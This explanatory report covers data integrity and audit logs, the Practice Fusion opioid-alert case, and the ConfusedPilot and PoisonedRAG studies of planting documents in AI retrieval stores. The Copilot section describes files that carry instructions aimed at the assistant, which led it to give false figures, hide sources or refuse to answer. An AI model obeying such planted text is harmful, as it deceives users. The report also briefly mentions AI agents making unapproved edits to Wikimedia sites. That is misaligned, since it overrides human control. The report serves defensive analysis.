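Nine medical and public health groups brought the second lawsuit, including the Vermont Medical Society and an association of AIDS nurses (Washington State Medical Association, *Defendants in WSMA v. Kennedy Agree to Restore Deleted Public Health Data*, 2025). In a September 2025 settlement, HHS agreed to restore more than 100 websites and resources (PBS, *Trump administration agrees to restore federal health data and websites*), including a tool for reducing HIV risk and information about opioid use among women. HHS told Fox News that it remained committed to removing "radical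 gender and DEI ideology" from federal programs, subject to the law.

Two Harvard physicians, Gordon Schiff and Celeste Royce, brought the third lawsuit. Each had co-written an article on a federal patient-safety website, one about suicide risk and the other about endometriosis. Palmer (2026), in *Censored Medical Research Restored to Federal Website*, reports that each article contained a sentence about LGBTQ or transgender patients, and that the site removed both articles after the authors declined to change them. In May 2025 a judge called this a likely "textbook example of viewpoint discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Schiff v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, and the articles were back online four days later. A February 2026 settlement made the restoration permanent and bars the government from removing more articles from the site on the basis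 of the order or the OPM memo, according to the ACLU's *Medical Researchers Win Permanent Restoration of Research on Federal Website*.

### Why permissions did not help

Whoever changed the heading in the veterans' file almost certainly had valid permission, because agency staff maintain these datasets and nothing suggests that an outsider made the change. Access control, which determines which accounts may edit a store, would have stopped an outsider but probably not this editor.

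Freilich and Kesselheim used modification dates to identify files that had changed, and copies archived by others to see what had changed. This works only if the copy predates the edit and the editor cannot alter or delete it. The Karolinska Institutet's own copy of PubMed met both conditions, so it could serve as a check on MeSH.

Such copies have become more common. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab has released more than 311,000 datasets collected in 2024 and 2025, and a group called dataindex.us monitors changes to federal data. HIV i-Base's *US government has altered scientific datasets since 20 January* urges others to copy PubMed too. But a copy contains only the old wording, so somebody has to compare it with the new wording to find an edit. The comparison doesn't show who made the edit or why.

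### What a sound audit log records

A log entry should let a reader reconstruct the change without asking the editor. Outsiders can fill in only part of such an entry for the veterans' file.

| Field | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Time | 5 March 2025 |
| Place | Column heading, title and description |
| Old text | "Gender", from an archived copy |
| New text | "Sex" |
| Account that made the edit | Unknown |
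| Reason | Unknown; the researchers infer the executive order |
| Person who approved it | Unknown |
| Whether the numbers or the survey question also changed | Unknown |

The agencies in the Doctors for America case needed the time and the reason for 222 pages. A complete log would have held both.

Editors could still rewrite such a log afterwards, so some systems link the entries in a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the same text always produces the same one. Each entry's fingerprint is calculated from its own text and the fingerprint before it:

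fingerprint of entry n = H(fingerprint of entry n − 1, text of entry n)

Here H is the hash function. A toy version that is easy to check by hand adds the values of the letters in the entry (A = 1 to Z = 26) to the previous fingerprint and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Text | Sum of letters | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish | 87 | 00 | 87 |
| 2 | Gender to sex | 136 | 87 | 23 |
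| 3 | Fix typo | 115 | 23 | 38 |

Suppose an editor later tries to hide the second change by rewriting its entry as "Fix title". Those letters add up to 105, and 87 + 105 = 192, so the fingerprint should now be 92. The log still has 23, so anyone who repeats the sum will notice the mismatch. If the editor also changes 23 to 92, the third entry's fingerprint will no longer match, because it was calculated from 23.

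The editor could also recalculate the third entry, which gives 92 + 115 = 207, or 07. Every entry then agrees with its neighbours, and the forgery succeeds unless someone outside the agency wrote down the old final fingerprint, 38. The chain still depends on an independent copy, but that copy can be a single number instead of a whole dataset.

The toy function is easy to cheat because any entry whose letters add up to 136 could replace the second one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A chain also makes legitimate deletions harder, such as when a person has the right to have data erased.

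### Edits that never reach the log

If the editor changes the column heading without writing an entry, the log still has three entries with the fingerprints 87, 23 and 38, and every sum is correct. The check passes because it compares the entries only with each other, not with the dataset. The veterans' file would also have passed, because its log was empty and there were no links between entries to check.

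A hash chain therefore helps only if no one can change the dataset without logging the change. Staff accounts would have no permission to write to the dataset directly. An editor would submit the new heading, the reason and the approval to a program, which would save both the change and its log entry or neither.

Whoever administers the program and the disks could still edit the file directly. One safeguard is to include a fingerprint of the whole dataset in every log entry. If the current file doesn't match the fingerprint in the latest entry, someone has changed the file outside the log, though the mismatch doesn't show who changed it or why.

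Editors also decide how to describe their changes. When federal agencies revise a survey or database, they can use a lengthy public comment procedure or a quick "non-substantive" review, usually for technical adjustments. A report by the Movement Advancement Project, a research group, found that 83% of the changes it examined went through the quick review, according to Mother Jones. Caroline Medina, who advises the group on data policy, considers them "meaningful changes" that should have gone out for comment.

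## Practice Fusion: a drug company paid to shape medical alerts

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplies software for patient records, let the opioid maker Purdue Pharma help design its medical alerts for nearly $1 million. The software issued the resulting alerts more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. Purdue was an outside company, whereas the staff who relabelled the federal health datasets worked for the agencies that published them.

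The alerts were a form of clinical decision support, software that gives doctors advice or reminders about the patient they are treating. Typically, someone turns part of a medical guideline into a rule and stores it in the record system. When a patient's data meet the rule's conditions, a message appears on the doctor's screen. If the guideline changes, someone has to update the rule.

Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules and used no language model, although Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020) described the technology as artificial intelligence. The case is a precedent on who may influence what a medical system recommends, rather than on AI.

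### Three rules and a menu

Most of what outsiders know about the deal comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in its agreement with prosecutors. The pain program had three alerts:

1. The first encouraged the doctor to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. The second suggested a longer pain questionnaire if the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in the previous three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain.
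3. The third prompted the doctor to make a treatment plan if the patient had scored 4 or more twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire.

The doctor chose the plan from an alphabetical drop-down menu of nine entries. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" came between "Nonpharmacologic", which covered physiotherapy and similar treatments, and "Pain resolved".

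Extended-release opioids are highly addictive. The label of Purdue's main product reserved it for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock treatment when other options had failed. The rules checked neither condition. A patient with a pain score of 5 for a sprained ankle in March and 6 for a toothache in May would have met the third rule, and the doctor would have seen extended-release opioids in the menu of treatments.

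### How Practice Fusion sold the alert

Practice Fusion gave doctors its software for free, and drug companies paid for some of the alerts in it. Its talks with Purdue began in autumn 2013. One early idea was to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but the companies dropped it. In April 2014 a colleague warned the sales representative on the account that letting a sponsor's money influence clinical decisions "has legal implications".

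By March 2015 the representative was telling colleagues that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant. On 31 March, Practice Fusion staff went to Purdue's headquarters and proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids. The targets included patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which are less dangerous than extended-release ones and earned Purdue less.

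Practice Fusion forecast that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue. Staff kept the forecast out of the written proposal and planned to present it in person. In an internal email, a senior vice president wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting money from Purdue's commercial budget.

The court papers give job titles instead of names.

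| Who | Part in the deal |
|---|---|
| Practice Fusion's sales representative | Ran the account at first and reported the falling doses |
| Its senior vice president for life sciences | Planned the pitch and how to fund the deal |
| Its director of national accounts | Forecast the extra sales, led the main pitch, passed on Purdue's edits and earned the only commission |
| Its chief medical officer | Helped design the alert and approved the opioid entry |
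| Purdue's director of eMarketing | Proposed edits to the alert |
| A Purdue brand manager | Discussed the proposal before the main pitch |

On 1 September 2015 Practice Fusion made that pitch to marketing staff from all three opioid brands. The contract took effect on 1 March 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $959,700, of which $815,100 was for the alert and $144,600 was for a retrospective analysis. Under the contract, the project would follow national guidelines and would not encourage the use of Purdue's products. According to notes from the first design call, success meant more prescriptions for Purdue's drugs.

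### What the sponsor changed

On 29 January 2016, before the contract took effect, Purdue's director of eMarketing asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started a patient on an extended-release opioid. Five days later, the director of national accounts sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. The chief medical officer approved it. Neither of the two Practice Fusion employees had experience treating pain with such drugs.

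In April, Purdue asked for a menu of the treatments named in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, plus opioids. The article included a warning that it was not clinical instruction for treating chronic pain. It listed extended-release drugs as a risk factor for overdose, along with precautions such as addiction screening and urine testing. The designers used its list of treatments but left out the precautions.

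The CDC had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain on 15 March. Staff at both companies read it while designing the alert but did not follow its recommendations.

| Guidance | What the alert did |
|---|---|
| CDC: start with immediate-release opioids | Listed both kinds together, even for patients who had never taken opioids |
| CDC: prefer non-opioid drugs and non-drug treatment for chronic pain | Gave opioids equal standing with them |
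| Product labelling: use only for severe pain that other treatments cannot control | Offered the drugs from a score of 4, without asking what the patient had tried |
| Federal quality measure: make a plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Prompted a plan only for chronic pain or repeated high scores |

Every treatment on the menu was real, so a reviewer looking only for false statements would have found none. But the menu presented unequal options as equal and left out the advice on choosing between them.

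Other drug companies also sponsored alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* lists 14 paid arrangements dating from November 2013 to August 2017. The government alleges that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts and set the conditions that triggered them, and in some cases drafted the wording. It also alleges that in at least one arrangement, Practice Fusion's own lawyers had noted that the guidance was "not the gold standard". Practice Fusion admitted wrongdoing only in the Purdue case. The agreed facts in that case show that Purdue influenced the menu and its source, but they do not establish who set the pain thresholds.

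### Did the alert change prescribing?

By the end of November 2016, the alert had appeared in 21 million visits by 7.5 million patients. Two weeks later, Practice Fusion told Purdue that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Its data also showed that patients on extended-release drugs had improved least often, with lower pain scores in 805 of 2,055 cases. Those patients may have started with worse pain, so this doesn't show that the drugs were less effective.

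A Purdue lawyer at the meeting said the program had not received a proper legal review, and considered pausing it. The alert stayed on while Purdue began a review. Practice Fusion supplied documents for the review that did not mention the commercial aim.

Practice Fusion admitted that healthcare providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference, because the later alerts appeared for patients in pain, whose doctors would prescribe more opioids anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) makes the stronger claim that the alerts caused "tens of thousands of additional prescriptions", but Practice Fusion agreed to admit this only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach. Prosecutors did not need the stronger claim, because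 US law bans taking payment in return for recommending a drug that federal health programs pay for.

### The settlement of January 2020

Practice Fusion settled on 27 January 2020 for $145 million. The total included a criminal fine of $25.4 million and the forfeiture of $959,700, the contract price. The remaining $118.6 million resolved civil claims, which covered the other sponsored alerts and allegations that the company had obtained federal certification falsely, including one that its software did not use the required standard medical vocabularies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the case was the first criminal action against a vendor of health records software.

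In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but ask the court to put them on hold, then seek dismissal if the company keeps its promises. Practice Fusion's agreement was to last three years. The company had told investigators several times that it had found nothing troubling. After prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to charge it, the company began to cooperate and removed its sponsored alerts.

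Prosecutors referred to Purdue only as "Pharma Co. X" in the court papers. Purdue pleaded guilty that November to conspiring with Practice Fusion and to two other felonies, according to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont).

The agreement also required Practice Fusion to put the underlying documents online. The site held more than 400, according to *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont. They served as a belated audit log of who had asked for each change and why. But prosecutors had to subpoena much of this material, and Practice Fusion had to keep the site up only while the agreement lasted.

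### Approval before an alert goes live

The rules for future sponsored alerts appear in an addendum included in an investor filing by Allscripts (2020), Practice Fusion's parent company. They barred sponsors from taking any part in an alert's design, wording, triggers or choice of guideline, though sponsors could still check it for safety and legal compliance. Sponsors could not pay from a sales or marketing budget, and Practice Fusion could no longer sell alerts by promising higher drug sales.

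Each sponsored alert also had to pass several checks before launch:

- Practice Fusion had to consult doctors who specialised in the relevant field.
- Its chief clinical officer had to write down the reason for leaving out any part of a guideline.
- Its compliance officer had to approve the alert in writing as medically appropriate, commercially neutral and consistent with guidelines.
- An independent oversight organisation then had up to 60 days to approve or reject it, with prosecutors settling any dispute.

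After launch, the company had to check each alert against current guidelines once a year.

These checks would very probably have stopped the pain alert. Purdue's marketing staff could not have edited it, and the chief clinical officer would have had to explain in writing why it did not follow the CDC's advice to start with immediate-release drugs.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Oversight Organization Mandate Addendum* (2020), Practice Fusion nominated two candidates for overseer and paid the one that prosecutors accepted. The overseer had to hire medical experts with no financial ties to the sponsor.

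The overseer resigned within two years, and in August 2021 prosecutors notified Practice Fusion of possible violations of its agreement with them. They alleged that the company had not hired a replacement, had not given the overseer enough access to information and witnesses, and had not paid some of the overseer's expenses. Practice Fusion denied this. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement & Release Agreement* (2022), it paid $200,000 without admitting a breach, and the original agreement ran 11 weeks longer, until 13 April 2023. The sum equals about 13 days of the $15,000 daily penalty in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Additional Compliance Terms* (2020).

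### If the sponsor supplies a document instead

Suppose an opioid maker wants to influence a record system's assistant, which answers doctors' questions from a store of guidelines and articles. If the maker paid the operator to add a document, most of the 2020 terms would work as intended. Their definition of decision support includes "contextually relevant reference information", which is broad enough to cover the assistant. Reviewers would ask which budget the money came from, and a specialist would look at the document.

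But the terms apply only when a sponsor funds the software's function or proposes to. If the maker gives the operator the document for free, the operator has no payment to declare. The maker could also pay experts to write a review article, which the operator's staff might later add in good faith. Nobody at the operator would have sold anything, so its compliance staff would find no incriminating emails. The terms also would not stop a company from planting recommendations in an assistant without the operator's consent.

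Timing is another weakness. A reviewer can read three rules and nine menu entries in an afternoon, and they stay the same until someone edits them, but a retrieval system's answers can change whenever someone adds a document. If approval covers only the launch, a document added the day after an annual check could influence answers for almost a year before anyone had to review it. To prevent this, the operator would need to treat each addition as a new launch, which is slow if an overseer can take 60 days.

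A reviewer can read every document and still miss the effect of the collection as a whole. Suppose the assistant gives the model the five passages that best match a question about chronic pain. At first all five come from independent guidelines, and one advises starting with immediate-release opioids. The sponsor then supplies an accurate, well-written article with four passages that match the question more closely. The model now gets those four and only one passage from the guidelines, which may not be the one about immediate-release opioids. As with the pain menu, a check for false statements would not catch the problem.

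Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing this if they tested the assistant's answers as well as the documents. They could ask it the same few hundred questions with and without the sponsor's article in the store, and have a specialist compare any answers that differ. The test would miss problems with questions nobody thought to include, but it would measure how the article changes the answers, whoever paid for it.

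The doctor also needs to know about the funding. The 2020 addendum does not itself require an on-screen notice naming an alert's sponsor. One added line would be enough to disclose the sponsor of a fixed alert, but for a retrieved article the operator would have to record the funding in each passage's provenance. Journals often print the funding statement at the end, so splitting an article into passages can separate the statement from the recommendation, as with the disclaimers on the restored federal web pages.

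## Microsoft 365 Copilot: write permission through shared files

When a company's assistant answers from staff files, an employee may be able to influence its answers just by saving a file that colleagues can read. Purdue, by comparison, needed a contract and nearly a million dollars to influence what Practice Fusion's software showed doctors.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant of this kind, works inside Microsoft's office programs and answers from the employer's files, e-mail, meetings and chats. Many of the files are in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared folders and internal sites.

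### What the permission check covers

According to Microsoft, Copilot shows users only the company data they have at least permission to view. The same limit applies to the index that Copilot searches by meaning, so two colleagues can ask the same question and get different answers. If a company also encrypts a file with a sensitivity label, Microsoft says that Copilot returns the contents only to users who have both the right to view the file and the right to extract text from it.

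The check is only as good as the permissions the company has set. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes that people who change departments often keep access they no longer need, and that Copilot will use it. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* gives the example of a finance analyst who always had access to a bonus spreadsheet but never looked for it. An ordinary question to Copilot can now bring it up. Administrators can limit this by restricting a site to a named group. According to Microsoft, this shuts out everyone else, even people with an old link.

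Copilot's access controls determine who may see a file, but not whose files should count as evidence. Suppose Eve, a saleswoman, writes a false report and shares it with Bob, a director. Because Bob may view the file, it passes the access check, and Copilot can use it to answer him. Write permission for her own file therefore lets Eve influence Copilot's answers to Bob.

### A false sales report

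In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin and Symmetry Systems, a data security company, tested this case on the commercial version of Copilot. The name comes from "confused deputy", a 1988 term for a trusted program tricked into acting for someone with fewer rights.

The attacker was an ordinary employee who could save a file on the company's drive and share it. She needed no permissions on her colleagues' files. She could not change the user's question, the model's weights or the servers.

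The researchers invented a clothing company in which Alice, a regional manager, reports that fleece jacket sales rose in all three parts of her region. Eve saves a report with a similar title, claiming that sales fell and the company is leaving the region. Bob then asks Copilot how sales are going. The researchers tried four versions of Eve's file.

| What Eve's file contained | What Bob got |
|---|---|
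| False figures only | Both reports, with a link to each |
| The same, plus a sentence claiming precedence over other files | Eve's report only, with a link |
| The same, plus a request for anonymity | Eve's report only, without a link |
| The same, plus a confidentiality notice | A refusal to answer, even from Alice's report |

The first version failed because Bob could see that the reports contradicted each other. If Eve had written about a subject that nobody else had covered, there would have been no true report to contradict hers, and false figures alone might have been enough.

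The other three versions worked because their extra sentences addressed the assistant instead of a human reader. The retrieved passages go into the same prompt as the system's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Forbidding the model to follow any instructions found in a document would also break legitimate uses. In an example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, a user asks for a sales summary written according to a tutorial in the company's files.

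The study is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it does. It reports how long the answers took to change but gives no success rate over many attempts, which later experiments on planted documents do measure. Its sample answers also give North Whoville's revenue as $11.1 million, "down by 65%", although the $11.1 million comes from Alice's report and the 65% fall from Eve's. Either Copilot mixed the two reports or the researchers wrote the examples by hand.

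### How soon it works and how long it lasts

The researchers timed the effect by repeating the same question until the answer changed. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one planted file, Copilot switched to the planted report after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, the switch took 406 seconds and the refusal to answer took 712 seconds (nearly 12 minutes). Companies are unlikely to review new files that quickly.

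After the researchers deleted the planted file, Copilot kept using it for about 42 seconds and gave a link that led to an error page. When they removed the false text but kept the file, Copilot kept using the text for about 74 seconds. Genuine documents stayed available for nearly three minutes after deletion, which matters if someone has shared a confidential file by mistake.

These times are much shorter than the two months for which Siri kept giving an offensive answer. Copilot's index updated almost as soon as the files changed. That limits the damage from an honest mistake, but someone who knows when the director prepares his quarterly plan can delete the file soon afterwards.

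Eve's figures can also keep appearing in Copilot's answers after her file is deleted. Bob might paste Copilot's answer into a planning memo and save it on the shared drive. Copilot indexes the memo, and the next colleague who asks gets Eve's figures from a document written by a director. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe this chain of events. To remove the figures, somebody would have to find and correct every document that had repeated them.

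### What Microsoft has changed since

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented ConfusedPilot at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a fix specific to ConfusedPilot, but it has patched other Copilot flaws, which Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes.

On the ConfusedPilot website, the researchers write that the problem also affects other RAG systems, and they mainly blame companies that set up access control badly. That explanation is only partly convincing, because their own example involves no such mistake. A saleswoman would normally be able to share a report with her director.

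Microsoft's Prompt Shield checks retrieved text for planted instructions. RoyChowdhury and colleagues list it as a defence, but warn that even an accurate detector misses some attacks and blocks some harmless documents. Prompt Shield also isn't designed to flag a file that contains only false numbers.

Companies can now investigate more easily. Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain* reports that administrators can use Purview, Microsoft's compliance software, to search Copilot's activity history, which includes prompts, responses and citations. The models behind Copilot have changed since 2024, so the same sentences may no longer work. But Microsoft still documents the rule that let Eve's file in, which is that Copilot may use any file Bob has permission to view.

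### One question, five controls

A company can close much of this gap with five controls, each of which builds on the one before.

1. Name an owner for each subject. Alice becomes responsible for regional sales figures and decides which documents on the subject count.
2. Keep approved documents in a separate collection. Everyone can read it, but only Alice and her deputy can submit documents to it. Eve can still save her report in her own folder.
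3. Review each document before the software indexes it. A finance controller, who doesn't work for Alice, compares the figures with the accounts and looks for text that addresses the assistant.
4. Label every passage, and not just every file, with its source, owner, version and approval date.
5. Log every answer together with the exact document versions behind it.

Suppose the controller approves version 2 of Alice's report on 12 January, and Bob asks about jacket sales on 20 January. The system searches the approved collection and finds two passages from version 2. The search can't return Eve's report because it isn't in the collection. Bob reads that sales rose and sees that the figures come from Alice's report, along with its approval date. The log stores the time, Bob's account, his question, the two passages with their version number, and the answer.

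On 26 January Alice finds that she mistyped the revenue for South Whoville and submits version 3. Once the controller has approved it, she searches the log for version 2 and finds that Bob and four others received the wrong figure, so she can contact all five. If the log held only a link to the report, that link would now lead to the corrected version, and nobody could tell what Bob had read.

A log of citations would not be enough either, because in the third version of the attack Bob's answer came entirely from Eve's file but cited nothing. The log has to record every passage the search gave to the model, cited or not. It also needs a copy of each version of the file, in case somebody deletes the file. A hash chain, as described for the federal datasets, would make entries harder to rewrite later.

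The hardest choice is what to do when the approved collection has no answer. If Bob asks about a region that Alice doesn't cover, the system can tell him that it found nothing, or it can search all the files he may view and mark the result as unreviewed. The second option is more useful, but it lets Eve's files affect his answers again. It seems reasonable for finding an old presentation, but a poor idea for finding figures that will be used to decide whether an office closes.

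### Delay and staff time

Without review, a new file can affect answers within minutes. With review, a document waits 12 hours on average if the controller clears the queue once a day, and three and a half days if she clears it once a week. During the wait, Copilot answers from the old version. Alice should be able to withdraw a document without review, just as a revert on a wiki should skip the waiting period before copying.

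Companies rarely publish what document review costs, so the staff time has to be estimated. If 1,000 employees each save or change ten files a day and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 10,000 files would take about 1,667 hours a day, the work of more than 200 full-time reviewers. Review is affordable only because the approved collection is small. If 30 files a day go into it, reviewing them takes five hours.

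With a small collection, Copilot also loses much of its appeal, because it can no longer find things in e-mail and chats that nobody would submit for approval. A company could start with subjects on which a false answer would do serious harm, such as prices, safety procedures and staff benefits, and leave the rest as it is.

### When an AI agent looks after the collection

A company may have an AI agent maintain the collection, which requires giving the agent write permission. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured what such agents can do and whose approval they need. The study covered three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, in 13 configurations. For each one, the researchers identified the smallest group of participants that could bring about each of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The possible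 participants were the agent, the user and a second AI model that reviews requests.

Eight of the 599 outcomes concern knowledge indexes:

- creating or deleting a collection
- inserting, updating or removing a record
- retrieving a protected record
- giving a user access to a collection, or taking it away

The table gives the results for all 599 outcomes in six of the configurations.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | One participant is enough | At least two must take part |
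|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 79 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 76 | 69 | 7 |

When Codex had to ask for approval, the only two outcomes it could not achieve were a password change and a group activation. It could therefore achieve all eight index outcomes in every mode, and in Full Access it needed no approval. The researchers assumed that the agent already had a login with the necessary rights.

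*AuthorityLens* does not show whether agents stay within the authority they have been given. The researchers supplied the approval decisions themselves and recorded only what was possible. Testing this would require giving agents a collection to maintain and a limit to respect, then counting how often they exceed it. The unapproved edits to Wikimedia's sites show that some agents act without permission, but not how common this is.

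The study does show that a restriction that looks strict can change nothing. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the usual way but still lets it run system commands, so it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini's Plan mode also removes the commands, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Similarly, disabling an agent's upload button does little to protect a company's collection if the agent still has the database password.

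Adding more agents doesn't necessarily add a check. The extra agents that Codex starts have the same authority as the first, so each can do alone whatever the first could. A check exists only if a second participant must agree. A company could give the agent a login that can only submit changes to a queue, and give the controller the right to publish them. The check still depends on her reading the changes. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer equally, however careful, and note that people accept most of the permission requests that agents send them.

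### A scheme with veto and appeal

None of the five controls helps somebody who thinks the owner or the reviewer is wrong. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a procedure for such disputes, called Prompt Commons. It covers prompts, the standing instructions that a public body gives its AI system, but a company could adapt it to a document collection.

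In the strictest of its three versions, maintainers review every prompt before release. Designated organisations, such as a disability group, can veto a prompt they consider harmful. The veto blocks release while reviewers decide, within a time limit, whether to accept, change or reject the prompt. Their decision goes into a public record and can be appealed. A log links each output to the prompt version behind it.

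Mushkani ran 50 invented complaints through each version. The average time to resolve one fell from 30.5 hours with open contributions to 11.8 with maintainers and 5.6 with vetoes. The figures show that a veto need not slow down corrections, but they depend on his assumptions about how each procedure works, so they can't predict how quickly a real city office would respond.

### What the EU AI Act requires

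The EU's AI Act requires some record-keeping and protection against manipulation, but only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as employment, education and credit assessment. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices. An assistant that tells Bob about jacket sales would normally fall outside both. An assistant that screens job applicants using a company's store of personnel files and hiring policies would fall under Annex III.

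The duties bind providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and so must deployers. Deployers must also manage the input data and arrange competent human oversight (European Commission, *Article 26*).

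Article 12 does not expressly require a log of document versions. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the reference database that the system checked. The AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the system and giving reference data a unique identifier. Alice needed records like these to find the five people who received the wrong figure, so requiring them is a sensible reading of "traceability", but a company could argue that the law requires less.

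Article 15(5) of the Act requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs by exploiting their vulnerabilities, as quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Where appropriate, the measures must address data poisoning and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act defines data poisoning as manipulating the training data set, according to the text on Mishcon de Reya's website.

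A false file in a document store does not fit these words well. The store isn't training data, although a lawyer could argue that a retrieved passage is an input. Eve is an employee who is allowed to save files, so she may not count as an unauthorised third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's rules on both robustness and cybersecurity. Until a court or a technical standard settles the question, a provider would be wise to treat the store as covered, because the general duty to be accurate and robust applies no matter who wrote the file.

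None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Nine days before that date, the European Union published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that starts using a hiring assistant in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years. Adding documents to the assistant's store would probably not count as a design change, even if this changed its answers about every applicant.

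## Experiments that plant false documents in a retrieval store

ConfusedPilot showed that one employee's file can change what Copilot tells a colleague, but not how often such attacks succeed. Other researchers have measured this by taking a public collection of documents, adding texts that support a false answer to a chosen question, and asking a retrieval system that question. The attack success rate is the share of test questions for which the system gives the planted answer.

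### Retrieval and adoption

Like any text added to a store, a planted text affects the answer only if the search returns it and the model then adopts its claim. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, expressed the attacker's goal as a formula, which in simplified form is:

choose Γ to maximise the share of questions Q for which LLM(Q, top k texts from D ∪ Γ) = R

The attacker changes only the store, from D to D ∪ Γ, where Γ is the set of planted texts. R is the false answer the attacker wants for question Q, and k is the number of texts the search passes to the model.

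If the model gives the false answer only after reading a planted text, the success rate is a product:

success rate = share of questions for which the search returns a planted text × share of those on which the model adopts its claim

Zou and colleagues compared their attack with two weaker ones on the same store. In the first, the planted texts took every place in the search results but made no false claim, and the attack succeeded on 3% of the questions. In the second, the texts made a false claim but included nothing to help the search find them. They took about half of the places, and the attack succeeded on 69% of the questions. The full attack, whose texts made a false claim and were also written to be found by the search, succeeded on 97%.

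### Five texts in a store of millions

Zou and colleagues used three public sets of questions, each with its own store. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and planted five texts per question. The search returned five texts for each question, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote the answers.

| Question set | Texts in the store | Correct without an attack | Attack success |
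|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 from Wikipedia | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 from Wikipedia | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 from web pages | 83% | 91% |

With seven other models, the attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 98%. The attacker could not read the store, query the model or examine the search software. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the search software usually made little difference.

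These results look surprising next to the size of the stores. Five texts in a store of a million make up

5 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005%

of it. But a search that returns five texts has only five places, and five planted texts can fill all of them, which is 100% of what the model reads. On Natural Questions, the planted texts took 4.8 of the five places on average.

The size of the store hardly affects whether a planted text is retrieved, because the search ranks texts by how well they match the question. A planted text competes only with the few genuine texts on the same subject. If the operator doubles the store by adding a million texts about other subjects, the planted share halves, but the top five results stay the same.

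The number of places matters much more. The table shows what share of the text the model reads is planted if the search ranks all the planted texts near the top.

| Texts the search returns | One planted text | Five planted texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 10% |

An attack can still succeed when planted texts fill only a small share of the retrieved passages. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, using 100 HotpotQA questions and a search that returned five passages. The false answer appeared in 96 replies with five planted texts per question, and in 60 with one, even though the model could also read four other passages. It appeared in 17 replies with no attack, so some of the apparent successes were the model's own mistakes.

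### One planted text per question

Five texts per question is a lot for an attacker with few chances to write to a store. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same in *ToxicRAG*, using 100 questions from each of the three sets. Their attacker knew the questions in advance but had no information about the model or the search software. The four models they attacked were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights.

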